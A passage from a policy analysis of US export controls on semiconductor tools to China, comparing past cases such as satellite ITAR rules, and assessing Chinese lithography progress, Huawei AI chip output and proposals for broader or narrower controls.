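The two estimates can't both measure the same thing, and neither isolates the effect of the rules. The association's starting point is four years too early, so any share lost between 1995 and 1998 had another cause. The market shrank after the telecoms crash of 2000, and European manufacturers merged into larger, stronger companies with government support. The small number of orders adds to the uncertainty. If operators order 25 large satellites in a year, five contracts account for 20 percentage points of market share.

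A Commerce Department survey published in 2014 suggests a smaller effect, at least in later years. Companies estimated that the controls had cost them between about $1 billion and $2 billion in sales from 2009 to 2012, or 2 to 4 per cent of the roughly $50 billion in worldwide revenue from making satellites in that period. The estimate leaves out customers who never asked for an offer, and it covers years a decade after the worst of the decline. Still, companies that wanted looser rules had no reason to understate their losses.

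In the clearest case of design-out, the French-Italian company Thales Alenia Space and its predecessor sold a version of their Spacebus satellite as "ITAR-free", after the initials of the US arms-export regulations. Several of these satellites flew on Chinese rockets between 2005 and 2012. They were difficult to build because a component for space has to survive radiation and extreme temperatures for fifteen years without repair, so engineers strongly prefer parts that have already flown. This record, which the industry calls flight heritage, protects a component supplier in the same way that a process of record protects a toolmaker.

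Thales Alenia made the best-known attempt to build satellites without American parts, but replacing every part was harder than the company had implied in its marketing. US officials found that the satellites contained radiation-resistant electronics from an American company, Aeroflex, supplied without the required licences. Aeroflex settled the case in 2013, and Thales Alenia stopped offering the satellites before Washington relaxed its rules.

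In November 2014, the United States relaxed its controls by moving most commercial satellites and their parts back to the Commerce Department's more permissive list. But it kept the ban on sending American satellite parts to China, so American satellites still could not be launched there, and the customers who had most wanted ITAR-free satellites still could not use American ones.

It is hard to tell how many other customers returned, partly because some had never left. Space Systems/Loral in California was one of the leading sellers of large commercial satellites in the years before the reform, so many foreign operators had accepted the paperwork to get a good product at a good price. A few years after the reform, orders for large communications satellites fell from around twenty a year to fewer than ten, while SpaceX began building thousands of small ones for its own network. SpaceX's output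 raises the American share of satellites made, but it isn't evidence that any former customers came back.

In 2004 the European Space Agency started a programme to develop European versions of critical components. European governments continued this work after 2014 because an American administration could tighten the rules again, and they wanted a supply of parts that Europe could rely on whatever the rules were. Chinese officials have at least as much reason to want a supply of chip tools that doesn't depend on American rules.

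In the satellite case, components are the closest parallel to chip tools, because a satellite maker has to prove that a new component works before switching to it. Satellite operators have fairly low switching costs, since they can buy their next satellite from a different company without altering the ones already in orbit. American satellite makers could therefore lose customers quickly and also win them back, but a component maker whose part had been replaced would have to wait for the next satellite design.

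### When Beijing discourages the purchase

A government can also stop its own companies from returning. In July 2025 Washington said it would again license sales to China of the H20, an Nvidia AI chip it had blocked in April. At the end of the month China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the chip. Nvidia denied the risks, and officials then reportedly urged Chinese companies to avoid the chip. In September the *Financial Times* reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip designed for China.

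Something similar happened after President Trump agreed in December 2025 to allow sales of the more powerful H200. Chinese authorities reportedly told customs officers in January 2026 not to let it in, and then approved a limited number of purchases.

Many of these buyers wanted Nvidia's chips, which were faster than the Chinese alternatives. Their engineers had also spent years writing software for Nvidia's chips, which made switching difficult, much as a fab's library of recipes does. The fall in sales was therefore not evidence that lock-in had weakened. Lock-in could still weaken over time, because engineers who have to work with Huawei's chips will write new software for them.

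Beijing has been more cautious about restricting foreign chipmaking tools than foreign AI chips. An AI company can often make up for slower chips by buying more of them, but a bad etcher reduces the number of working chips a fab produces. Beijing reportedly requires half the machines on new lines to be Chinese, which leaves fabs free to choose foreign suppliers for the other half, and it seems to make exceptions where no Chinese machine is good enough. But if Washington lifted its controls, Beijing could immediately raise the quota, and American toolmakers would then win back fewer orders than the fabs wanted to give them.

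### What makes the loss last

| Case | Switching cost | Performance gap | Trust in renewed supply | State direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliates Rule | High, as for chip tools generally | Varies by tool | Low, since the suspension is temporary | Quota for domestic tools |
| Hydrogen fluoride | Low | Closed within about two years | Damaged | Subsidies, no quota |
| Photoresist | High | Still large | Equally damaged | Subsidies, no quota |
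| Satellites | Low for operators, high for parts | Small for satellites, larger for some parts | Low, especially for launches from China | European funding for domestic parts |
| Nvidia chips | High, because of software | Large | Low | Officials discouraged purchases |

The performance gap between local and foreign products is the most likely deciding factor in whether customers return. In the Korean case, distrust and state support were about the same for every material, but buyers left Japanese suppliers for good only where a local product could match the Japanese one. Low switching costs helped Korean companies reach that point by making trials cheap. Trials of chip tools are expensive, so a ban has to last longer before the gap can close.

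How long a restriction must last depends on the tool. Six weeks was too short for any tool. The October 2022 controls have lasted long enough for fabs to qualify a tool and then improve it in production. The satellite rules lasted more than fifteen years, but Thales Alenia still had not managed without American electronics, so time alone doesn't guarantee a substitute.

Distrust seems to work more slowly. Korean fabs still bought Japanese photoresist, and foreign operators still bought Californian satellites, but distrust keeps money going to the alternative after the restriction ends, as it did for European space components. A second-best supplier that would otherwise have closed can then keep improving. This effect is likely to be strong in China, where the state was paying for domestic tools long before the controls.

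State orders can keep a foreign supplier's sales down even when its product is much better, but the loss lasts only as long as the orders do. If buyers learn to use the domestic product well in the meantime, the supplier's loss of lock-in outlasts the orders.

On this evidence, if Washington lifted its controls, American companies would probably not regain their old position in polishing and cleaning tools, or in the easier etch and deposition steps at mature fabs. Chinese machines are already good enough for this work, and fabs have been buying them for years. For inspection and the hardest steps of advanced etch and deposition, most fabs would probably buy American tools again if Beijing let them, and keep a Chinese supplier in reserve.

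## What the loss of lock-in means for leverage over AI chips

American toolmakers would probably regain only some of their Chinese customers if the controls ended. Washington hasn't necessarily lost the same share of its power over China's chip industry, because a government can still be able to limit what a fab produces after toolmakers lose their commercial hold on it, and the reverse is also possible.

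Leverage weakens when a fab approves a substitute, but sales may fall much later or not at all. A fab that has approved a Chinese etcher may keep buying American ones for years because they work better. The American company has lost few sales, but a ban would no longer hurt the fab much, so the US government has lost most of its leverage there. In another fab, nine out of ten machines might be Chinese, but production would still stop without the few that only ASML makes.

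Leverage can also pass from one government to another. When a fab replaces Lam's etchers with Tokyo Electron's, direct control of the supply moves from the U.S. government to the Japanese government.

### Why one missing step is enough

The scarcest step or ingredient limits how many AI chips a chipmaker can finish. Suppose a company can etch 60,000 wafers a month and expose 40,000, but can get enough memory for the chips on only 10,000. It can finish the chips from only 10,000 wafers a month, and doubling its etchers wouldn't raise that number.

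A leading AI chip needs both an advanced processor and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. China therefore needs a full set of tools for making both.

| Step or input | Chinese substitute in late 2026 | Good enough for an advanced line? |
|---|---|---|
| Polishing and cleaning | In production for years | Mostly |
| Etch and deposition | In production at the leading fabs | For many steps, but not the hardest |
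| Inspection | Some measuring tools in use | Only at a cost in yield |
| Immersion lithography | First machines due for delivery, still need testing | Not yet |
| EUV lithography | A prototype that has made no working chips | No |
| Light-sensitive coating | Almost none for the relevant machines | No |
| HBM | Older generations, with output rising fast | In small quantities |

### Chinese lithography machines

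SMIC appeared in early 2026 to be testing an immersion lithography machine from the Shanghai company Yuliangsheng, according to China technology analyst Paul Triolo's American Affairs essay *Innovation under Pressure* (2026). Yuliangsheng probably designed the machine for 28-nanometre chips. SMIC has bought enough ASML machines that it doesn't yet need Yuliangsheng's for the most demanding layers of its 7-nanometre chips.

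In July the state-owned company Shanghai Aishengna began producing immersion machines after absorbing teams from Yuliangsheng and the older lithography company SMEE, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). It planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. The newspaper's source said the machines needed more testing and were far from matching ASML's. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) compares the five with ASML's 130 a year. Other reports attribute a higher figure of up to 12 deep-ultraviolet machines to Yuliangsheng, but that may include simpler models.

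The comparison with 130 understates how important the Chinese effort could be. If an ASML machine exposes 200 wafers an hour for 600 hours a month, and a 7-nanometre wafer needs 40 exposures, one machine can support 3,000 wafers a month. Five Chinese machines at half the speed could then support 7,500. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively puts SMIC's advanced capacity at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, so five working machines would add an eighth to that capacity.

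The harder problem is accuracy. Each exposure has to line up with the pattern already on the wafer, and a machine accurate enough for 28-nanometre chips may not be accurate enough for 7-nanometre ones.

Two forecasts of when China will overcome this problem use different milestones. The investment bank UBS expects China to produce immersion machines in high volume within two to five years, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggests that fabs will be using Chinese machines to make 7-nanometre chips on a large commercial scale in the mid-2030s. Both forecasts could be right, since China could reach UBS's milestone years earlier.

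AI Futures Project bases its dates on ASML's history. It treats Yuliangsheng's prototype as roughly equal to ASML's machines of 2007. ASML shipped a machine capable of making 7-nanometre chips eight years after that, and TSMC began commercial production at that node eleven years after 2007. Adding those gaps to 2025 gives 2033 to 2036.

This method may give dates that are too late. ASML spent part of its eleven years waiting for the rest of the industry to need 7-nanometre chips, whereas SMIC already makes them and can tell a Chinese supplier exactly what it needs. Chinese engineers can also take ASML machines apart and use AI to write code and run simulations. But ASML had suppliers such as the optics company Zeiss, which was a world leader before the work began, while Chinese companies supply less than 1 per cent of even the coatings for deep-ultraviolet lithography.

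A Chinese EUV machine is further away. China completed a prototype in early 2025 that generates EUV light, but UBS thinks a production machine is unlikely within ten years, and AI Futures Project expects commercial use between 2037 and 2044. ASML needed 17 years and €6 billion to bring the technology to market, according to IAPS.

Triolo describes a best case in which Huawei's network of companies makes small numbers of chips with EUV by 2027. He calls it speculative, and it rests on unverified industry talk. He also gives good reasons to doubt it. China has no proven supplier of the most advanced machines for writing EUV masks, the plates that carry the circuit pattern, and would need coatings and mask inspection that it doesn't yet have.

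### How the EUV ban helps Chinese etchers

Without EUV, SMIC prints its finest features by multiple patterning. In the simplest version, engineers split a pattern too dense for one exposure across several masks, then expose and etch the wafer once for each mask.

Another version uses fewer exposures but more deposition. The fab prints parallel lines, coats them with a thin film, and etches the film until it remains only on the sides of each line. It then removes the original lines, leaving two narrower lines in place of each one. Repeating the process turns each original line into four.

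Both versions add work for the tools that Chinese companies make best. Suppose ten layers of a chip each take one exposure and one etch with EUV, but four of each without it. Without EUV, the fab then needs 30 extra etches per wafer. At 35,000 wafers a month, the capacity American Affairs gives for each of SMIC's two most advanced fabs, that is more than a million extra etches a month.

The EUV ban has therefore enlarged the market for etchers and deposition tools, and given their makers more production wafers to learn from. Some of the benefit goes to Japanese toolmakers, since SMIC uses their machines too. But Triolo writes that Naura's tools are already central to multiple patterning at China's advanced fabs. If he is right, the EUV ban has helped Chinese toolmakers replace American ones, even though it has limited Chinese chips more than any other control.

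Multiple patterning is still a poor replacement for EUV. In the same example, the wafer goes through 30 extra exposures and 30 extra etches. If each of these 60 steps spoils one chip in a thousand, the fab loses about 6 per cent of its chips. The extra exposures also take up machine time, so the fab's lithography machines handle far fewer wafers.

### Inspection

Sources disagree about how far China has come in making inspection tools. *Protecting the Foundation* (McGuire, 2025) says companies from the United States and its allies hold the whole market for advanced inspection and measuring tools. Industry executives interviewed for Nikkei Asia's *Can China build its own ASML?* said SMIC and the leading memory makers had replaced some foreign measuring tools. Both accounts can be true if the Chinese tools do the easier measurements. This would also fit Bernstein's estimate that Chinese companies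 had only about a tenth of their home market for inspection tools in 2025.

A fab can keep running with poor inspection, but it wastes more wafers. Suppose one of ten etchers develops a fault on a line that processes 40,000 wafers a month. If inspection finds the fault the next day, the fab loses about 130 wafers. If nobody notices until the finished chips fail their tests four weeks later, it loses about 3,700. By controlling inspection tools, the United States can therefore make Chinese AI chips scarcer and more expensive, but probably can't stop production. American influence is strongest in inspection tools because KLA, an American company, leads the market.

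### How many AI chips China makes

The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce 1.5 million of them in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia will produce 5.9 million. The gap in computing power is far wider because Nvidia's chips are much faster. Huawei's output would be equivalent to 880,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022, and Nvidia's to 23 million, so Huawei would produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia.

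IAPS's estimate is lower, putting China's domestic production in 2026 at 1 to 2 per cent of what American companies produce. The two estimates are compatible because IAPS compares China with all American companies and counts only domestic production, whereas a third of the chips in Epoch AI's estimate depend on foreign memory.

| Huawei chip | Estimated units, 2026 | Likely source of memory |
|---|---|---|
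| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory that Chinese companies can make |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Half of the chips Huawei produces use slower memory instead of HBM, which limits the work they can do well. The stockpile of foreign HBM should run out in 2026.

The size of Chinese data centres also suggests a shortage of chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated in November 2026, estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has computing power equal to 81,000 H100s. The site is one of China's largest AI data centres, but it has only about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. One site is weak evidence about national output, because Huawei sells chips to many customers and could spread its own among several sites. Horinger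 also uses the older 910B and 910C chips, so its size mostly depends on what Huawei could make or buy before 2026.

### Which constraint binds

HBM is the tightest limit at present. SMIC's capacity to make processors would become the limit only if its yields were very low. Each Ascend 950 or 910C contains two processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations, so 1.5 million chips need three million good dies. American Affairs mentions thirty good dies per wafer in one place and fewer than ten in another. Huawei needs about 8,300 wafers a month if each yields thirty good dies, or 14 per cent of SMIC's estimated advanced capacity, and about 31,000 if each yields eight, or just over half. SMIC also has to make Huawei's phone chips and other companies' AI chips, so at the lower yield it would have little capacity to spare.

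Memory should become less of a limit on Huawei. Epoch AI relies on forecasts that CXMT, China's main HBM maker, will increase the wafers it devotes to HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 at the end of 2028. Nvidia's access to usable HBM goes from about 73 times what Chinese suppliers can give Huawei in 2026 to 11 times in 2028. Over the same period, the computing power Nvidia gets from each gigabyte of memory rises from about three times Huawei's to nine times. By 2028 the main limit is therefore the performance of Huawei's chips, which is where the lack of EUV does the most harm. SMIC's best mass-production process fits about half as many transistors into a given area as the TSMC process Nvidia uses.

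To see how much difference memory could make on its own, Epoch AI imagined that Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese companies could supply. Huawei would still produce only about 11 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia.

The loss of American lock-in matters most for the constraint that currently holds Huawei back most. CXMT has had to expand without new American tools since January 2025, according to Triolo, so Chinese and Japanese etchers and deposition tools are helping to remove that constraint. They can't remove the next one, and CXMT also still needs foreign lithography. Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told Congress in *Export Control Loopholes* (2025) that production of both Huawei's chips and HBM depends entirely on ASML's immersion machines.

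Measuring Huawei's output as a percentage of Nvidia's can give a misleading impression of what the controls achieve. Epoch AI calculates that, on optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Huawei could make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030. That is at most 18 per cent of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028, but at least thirteen times Huawei's output in 2026. This result could satisfy a government that wants to stay ahead of China, but not one that wants to keep China from training a particular kind of AI model at all.

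### The case for denying more

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who worked on export controls in the US government, told Congress that controls on chipmaking tools are the "single most decisive leverage point" the United States has in its technology competition with China. He argued that China has long wanted its own tools but finds them harder to copy than almost anything else, so Washington should restrict more tools and make its allies do the same.

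His main proposal would ban sales to China of all tools that can process 300-millimetre wafers, the size every advanced fab uses. He would also extend controls on parts and service to Japanese and Dutch companies unless their governments matched the American rules.

Allen's evidence that substitution was Chinese policy long before the controls supports McGuire's premise. It suggests that further controls would add little to demand for domestic tools but could still deprive Chinese toolmakers of foreign parts and advice. Allen also notes that earlier controls reversed China's progress in storage memory and smartphone chip design, though he is unsure how long the setbacks will last. He is more cautious than McGuire about the overall effect.

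Ball put more weight on cooperation. He thought the US rules for American companies were sound, but he called the gap between them and allied rules the "worst of both worlds" because American companies lost revenue while China still got the technology. He recommended diplomacy first and, if that failed soon, extending US jurisdiction to foreign tools that contain American technology.

Ball's complaint is persuasive for etch and deposition but less so for lithography, where no American company is losing sales to ASML and Dutch controls have held back China's most advanced chips since 2019.

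McGuire's 300-millimetre ban is harder to defend. Most modern fabs for mature chips also use 300-millimetre wafers, so the ban would close most of the Chinese market to American companies and leave it to Chinese ones. TrendForce cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that Chinese spending on wafer-processing equipment will rise from $44.3 billion in 2026 to $60.7 billion in 2028. By the Semiconductor Industry Association's reasoning about market size, the ban would give Chinese toolmakers far more reason to invest.

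McGuire can answer that a fab with only Chinese equipment probably couldn't make chips more advanced than 90 nanometres in 2025, so the ban would stop Chinese fabs from expanding while Chinese toolmakers caught up. But lithography was the main reason for that limit, so a ban on new immersion lithography machines alone would have much of the same effect on advanced chips while letting Lam and Applied keep selling etch and deposition tools to mature fabs.

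Controls on etchers would still be useful if the controls on lithography leaked. China bought 90 immersion lithography machines from ASML in 2024, by McGuire's figures, compared with 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022. With so many machines already in the country, a ban on new ones can't stop SMIC from expanding for some time, but a shortage of etchers might. This argument for controlling etchers would have been strong four years ago, but it is weaker now that Chinese fabs have qualified domestic etchers for many steps.

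### The case for narrower controls

Reinsch and colleagues and Triolo object that broad unilateral controls use up American leverage by restricting tools that China can replace. Triolo goes furthest, saying that the attempt to control technological chokepoints has failed and that the October 2022 rules "added rocket fuel" to Chinese toolmakers' efforts to enter leading fabs. He says Washington can now slow those companies only by relaxing the controls.

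Triolo's evidence is strongest for etch and deposition, where AMEC and Naura replaced American suppliers at YMTC, CXMT and SMIC and so gained production experience much sooner than they otherwise could have. What happened at YMTC's fabs after they lost American suppliers is consistent with this, although Triolo was too optimistic in reporting that YMTC's third fab would be equipped entirely with domestic tools.

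But Triolo's evidence doesn't show that the controls failed to limit AI chip production. He describes low yields on Huawei's processors, and says advanced production at both SMIC and Huawei depends significantly on how the Dutch government licenses ASML's exports and support. Chinese toolmakers can do very well while AI chips remain scarce, because making those chips requires steps that Chinese tools can't yet perform.

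Triolo's remedy of relaxing the American rules is also doubtful. It would not end Beijing's 50 per cent quota, which Triolo himself says officials typically enforce by rejecting plans that fall short of it, or break up the network of about two thousand companies that Huawei leads.

Chinese chip executives are less confident in their industry than Triolo is. Tom's Hardware's *China's top chip execs claim ASML alternative 'small, fragmented, and weak'* reports that senior figures from SMIC, YMTC and Naura described Chinese equipment makers in those words and called for a national effort to catch up. They were asking for state help, so they had a reason to sound worried.

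Critics of unilateral controls also warn about pressure on allies. CSET argued in 2022 that a rule covering foreign-made tools works in the short run but encourages foreign companies to remove American technology in the long run. It recommended a new agreement among the main toolmaking countries instead. McGuire replies that removing American technology is nearly impossible, because every tool contains chips and nobody can make advanced chips without that technology.

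Both are probably right about different periods. A Japanese toolmaker can't remove all American technology from its machines by next year, but it can start choosing Japanese valves and software, and over ten years its government could help it do more. Allies can also resist politically long before any company has redesigned a machine, as the Dutch government is doing over the MATCH Act.

Timing complicates both McGuire's and Triolo's arguments. Washington would lose little by waiting to ban more tools if they are as hard to copy as McGuire believes. But if China can replace them as fast as Triolo believes, lifting the controls would preserve little leverage. A ban is most useful for a tool that China will eventually copy, but only after the years when the missing chips matter most.

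### Banning now or threatening to ban later

A government can use a chokepoint by banning exports, which reduces output at once, or by threatening a ban to influence the other side. The threat works only while fabs lack a qualified substitute. But a government that holds a ban in reserve also loses this leverage if China develops a substitute in the meantime.

The choice depends on how hard China works on a substitute before any ban. Suppose a ban on one type of tool would leave China with 100,000 fewer AI chips a year until its fabs qualified a domestic version, which would take Chinese companies four years at full effort or six at their ordinary pace.

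| When the ban starts | Chinese effort before then | Years of work left | AI chips denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | – | 4 | 400,000 |
| In three years | None | 4 | 400,000 |
| In three years | Ordinary pace | 2 | 200,000 |
| In three years | Full effort, in expectation of a ban | 1 | 100,000 |

Delaying the export controls loses none of their effect if China eases off developing substitutes while it can still buy the tool, but loses three-quarters of the effect if the threat of controls alone makes China work on substitutes at full speed.

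The value of chips can also change. Suppose that after three years a ban would deny China 500,000 chips a year instead of 100,000. An immediate ban would then deny China 800,000 chips over four years. Waiting would deny it a million if it had been qualifying substitutes at its ordinary pace, but only 500,000 if it had been doing so as fast as it could. Waiting makes sense only if later chips matter much more and China isn't already hurrying to qualify substitutes.

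China is rushing to develop its own lithography machines. The state is funding several competing designs and would be unlikely to stop if Washington promised not to restrict ASML's sales. Waiting also lets Chinese fabs stockpile imported machines, which weakens the threat of a later ban even if no Chinese machine ever works. The case for banning immersion machines early is therefore good, though it would have been better before Chinese fabs made their purchases in 2023 and 2024.

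At mature fabs, by contrast, a ban on foreign etchers would speed up substitution considerably. Many of these fabs have been slow to give Chinese tools production time while they could buy foreign ones, as AMEC's appeal on state television suggests. They are qualifying substitutes at closer to the ordinary pace, or barely trying. The ban would also do little to limit AI chips, because mature fabs don't make advanced processors.

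A threat can win concessions only if China believes Washington will hold back in return. Washington has made that hard to believe by repeatedly tightening its rules. It also isn't clear what China could offer, because the controls exist to slow Chinese AI, and Beijing won't agree to that in exchange for etching tools.

### Tools, parts and service

A ban on new tools mainly stops a fab from growing, while bans on parts or service can reduce its existing output. The table gives rough judgements of how soon each ban would hurt production and how long China would need to replace what it lost.

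| What the ban covers | When production suffers | Time to replace the loss |
|---|---|---|
| New etch and deposition tools | When the fab next expands | About two years for many steps, longer for the hardest |
| New immersion machines | When stockpiles run out, around 2029 for CXMT and YMTC | Two to ten years, depending on the accuracy required |
| Spare parts | When stocks run out | Months for simple parts, years for lasers and lenses |
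| Parts for Chinese toolmakers | When their stocks run out | Short if Japan sells an equivalent |
| Service for ASML machines | Probably within months | Unknown |

Export controls on parts are most useful against Chinese toolmakers, because they make the substitute tools worse. But McGuire points out that Japan and the United States are the two largest suppliers of these parts, that allies hardly restrict them, and that toolmakers often design machines to accept parts from competing suppliers. An American ban alone therefore mostly moves orders to Japan. Ball adds that American and allied companies may still legally sell China some of the components used in EUV machines. Banning those sales would cost toolmakers little business and protect EUV lithography, the step China is furthest from mastering.

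Service is the hardest of these to stockpile, because a fab can store a lithography machine for three years but still needs an engineer to realign it. Dutch and Japanese engineers still work on site at some advanced Chinese fabs, including SMIC's and Huawei's. McGuire thinks China probably couldn't keep its immersion machines running without ASML's help.

In the closest precedent, YMTC's first two fabs were still running near full capacity more than three years after losing American service. SMIC, however, has had to leave some foreign machines idle. No Chinese fab has yet had to run ASML's machines without the company's support, and those machines are more complex than etchers and need far more precise alignment. YMTC's experience therefore suggests that McGuire may be overconfident about a complete stop, but not that a service ban would fail.

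A service ban also risks driving fabs to abandon foreign tools, as the Semiconductor Industry Association described. This risk is large for etchers, especially at mature fabs, but small for lithography in the near term because fabs have nothing comparable to switch to. A ban limited to lithography at advanced fabs would avoid most of the risk, but it would need the Dutch government's cooperation or an American rule that overrode its objections.
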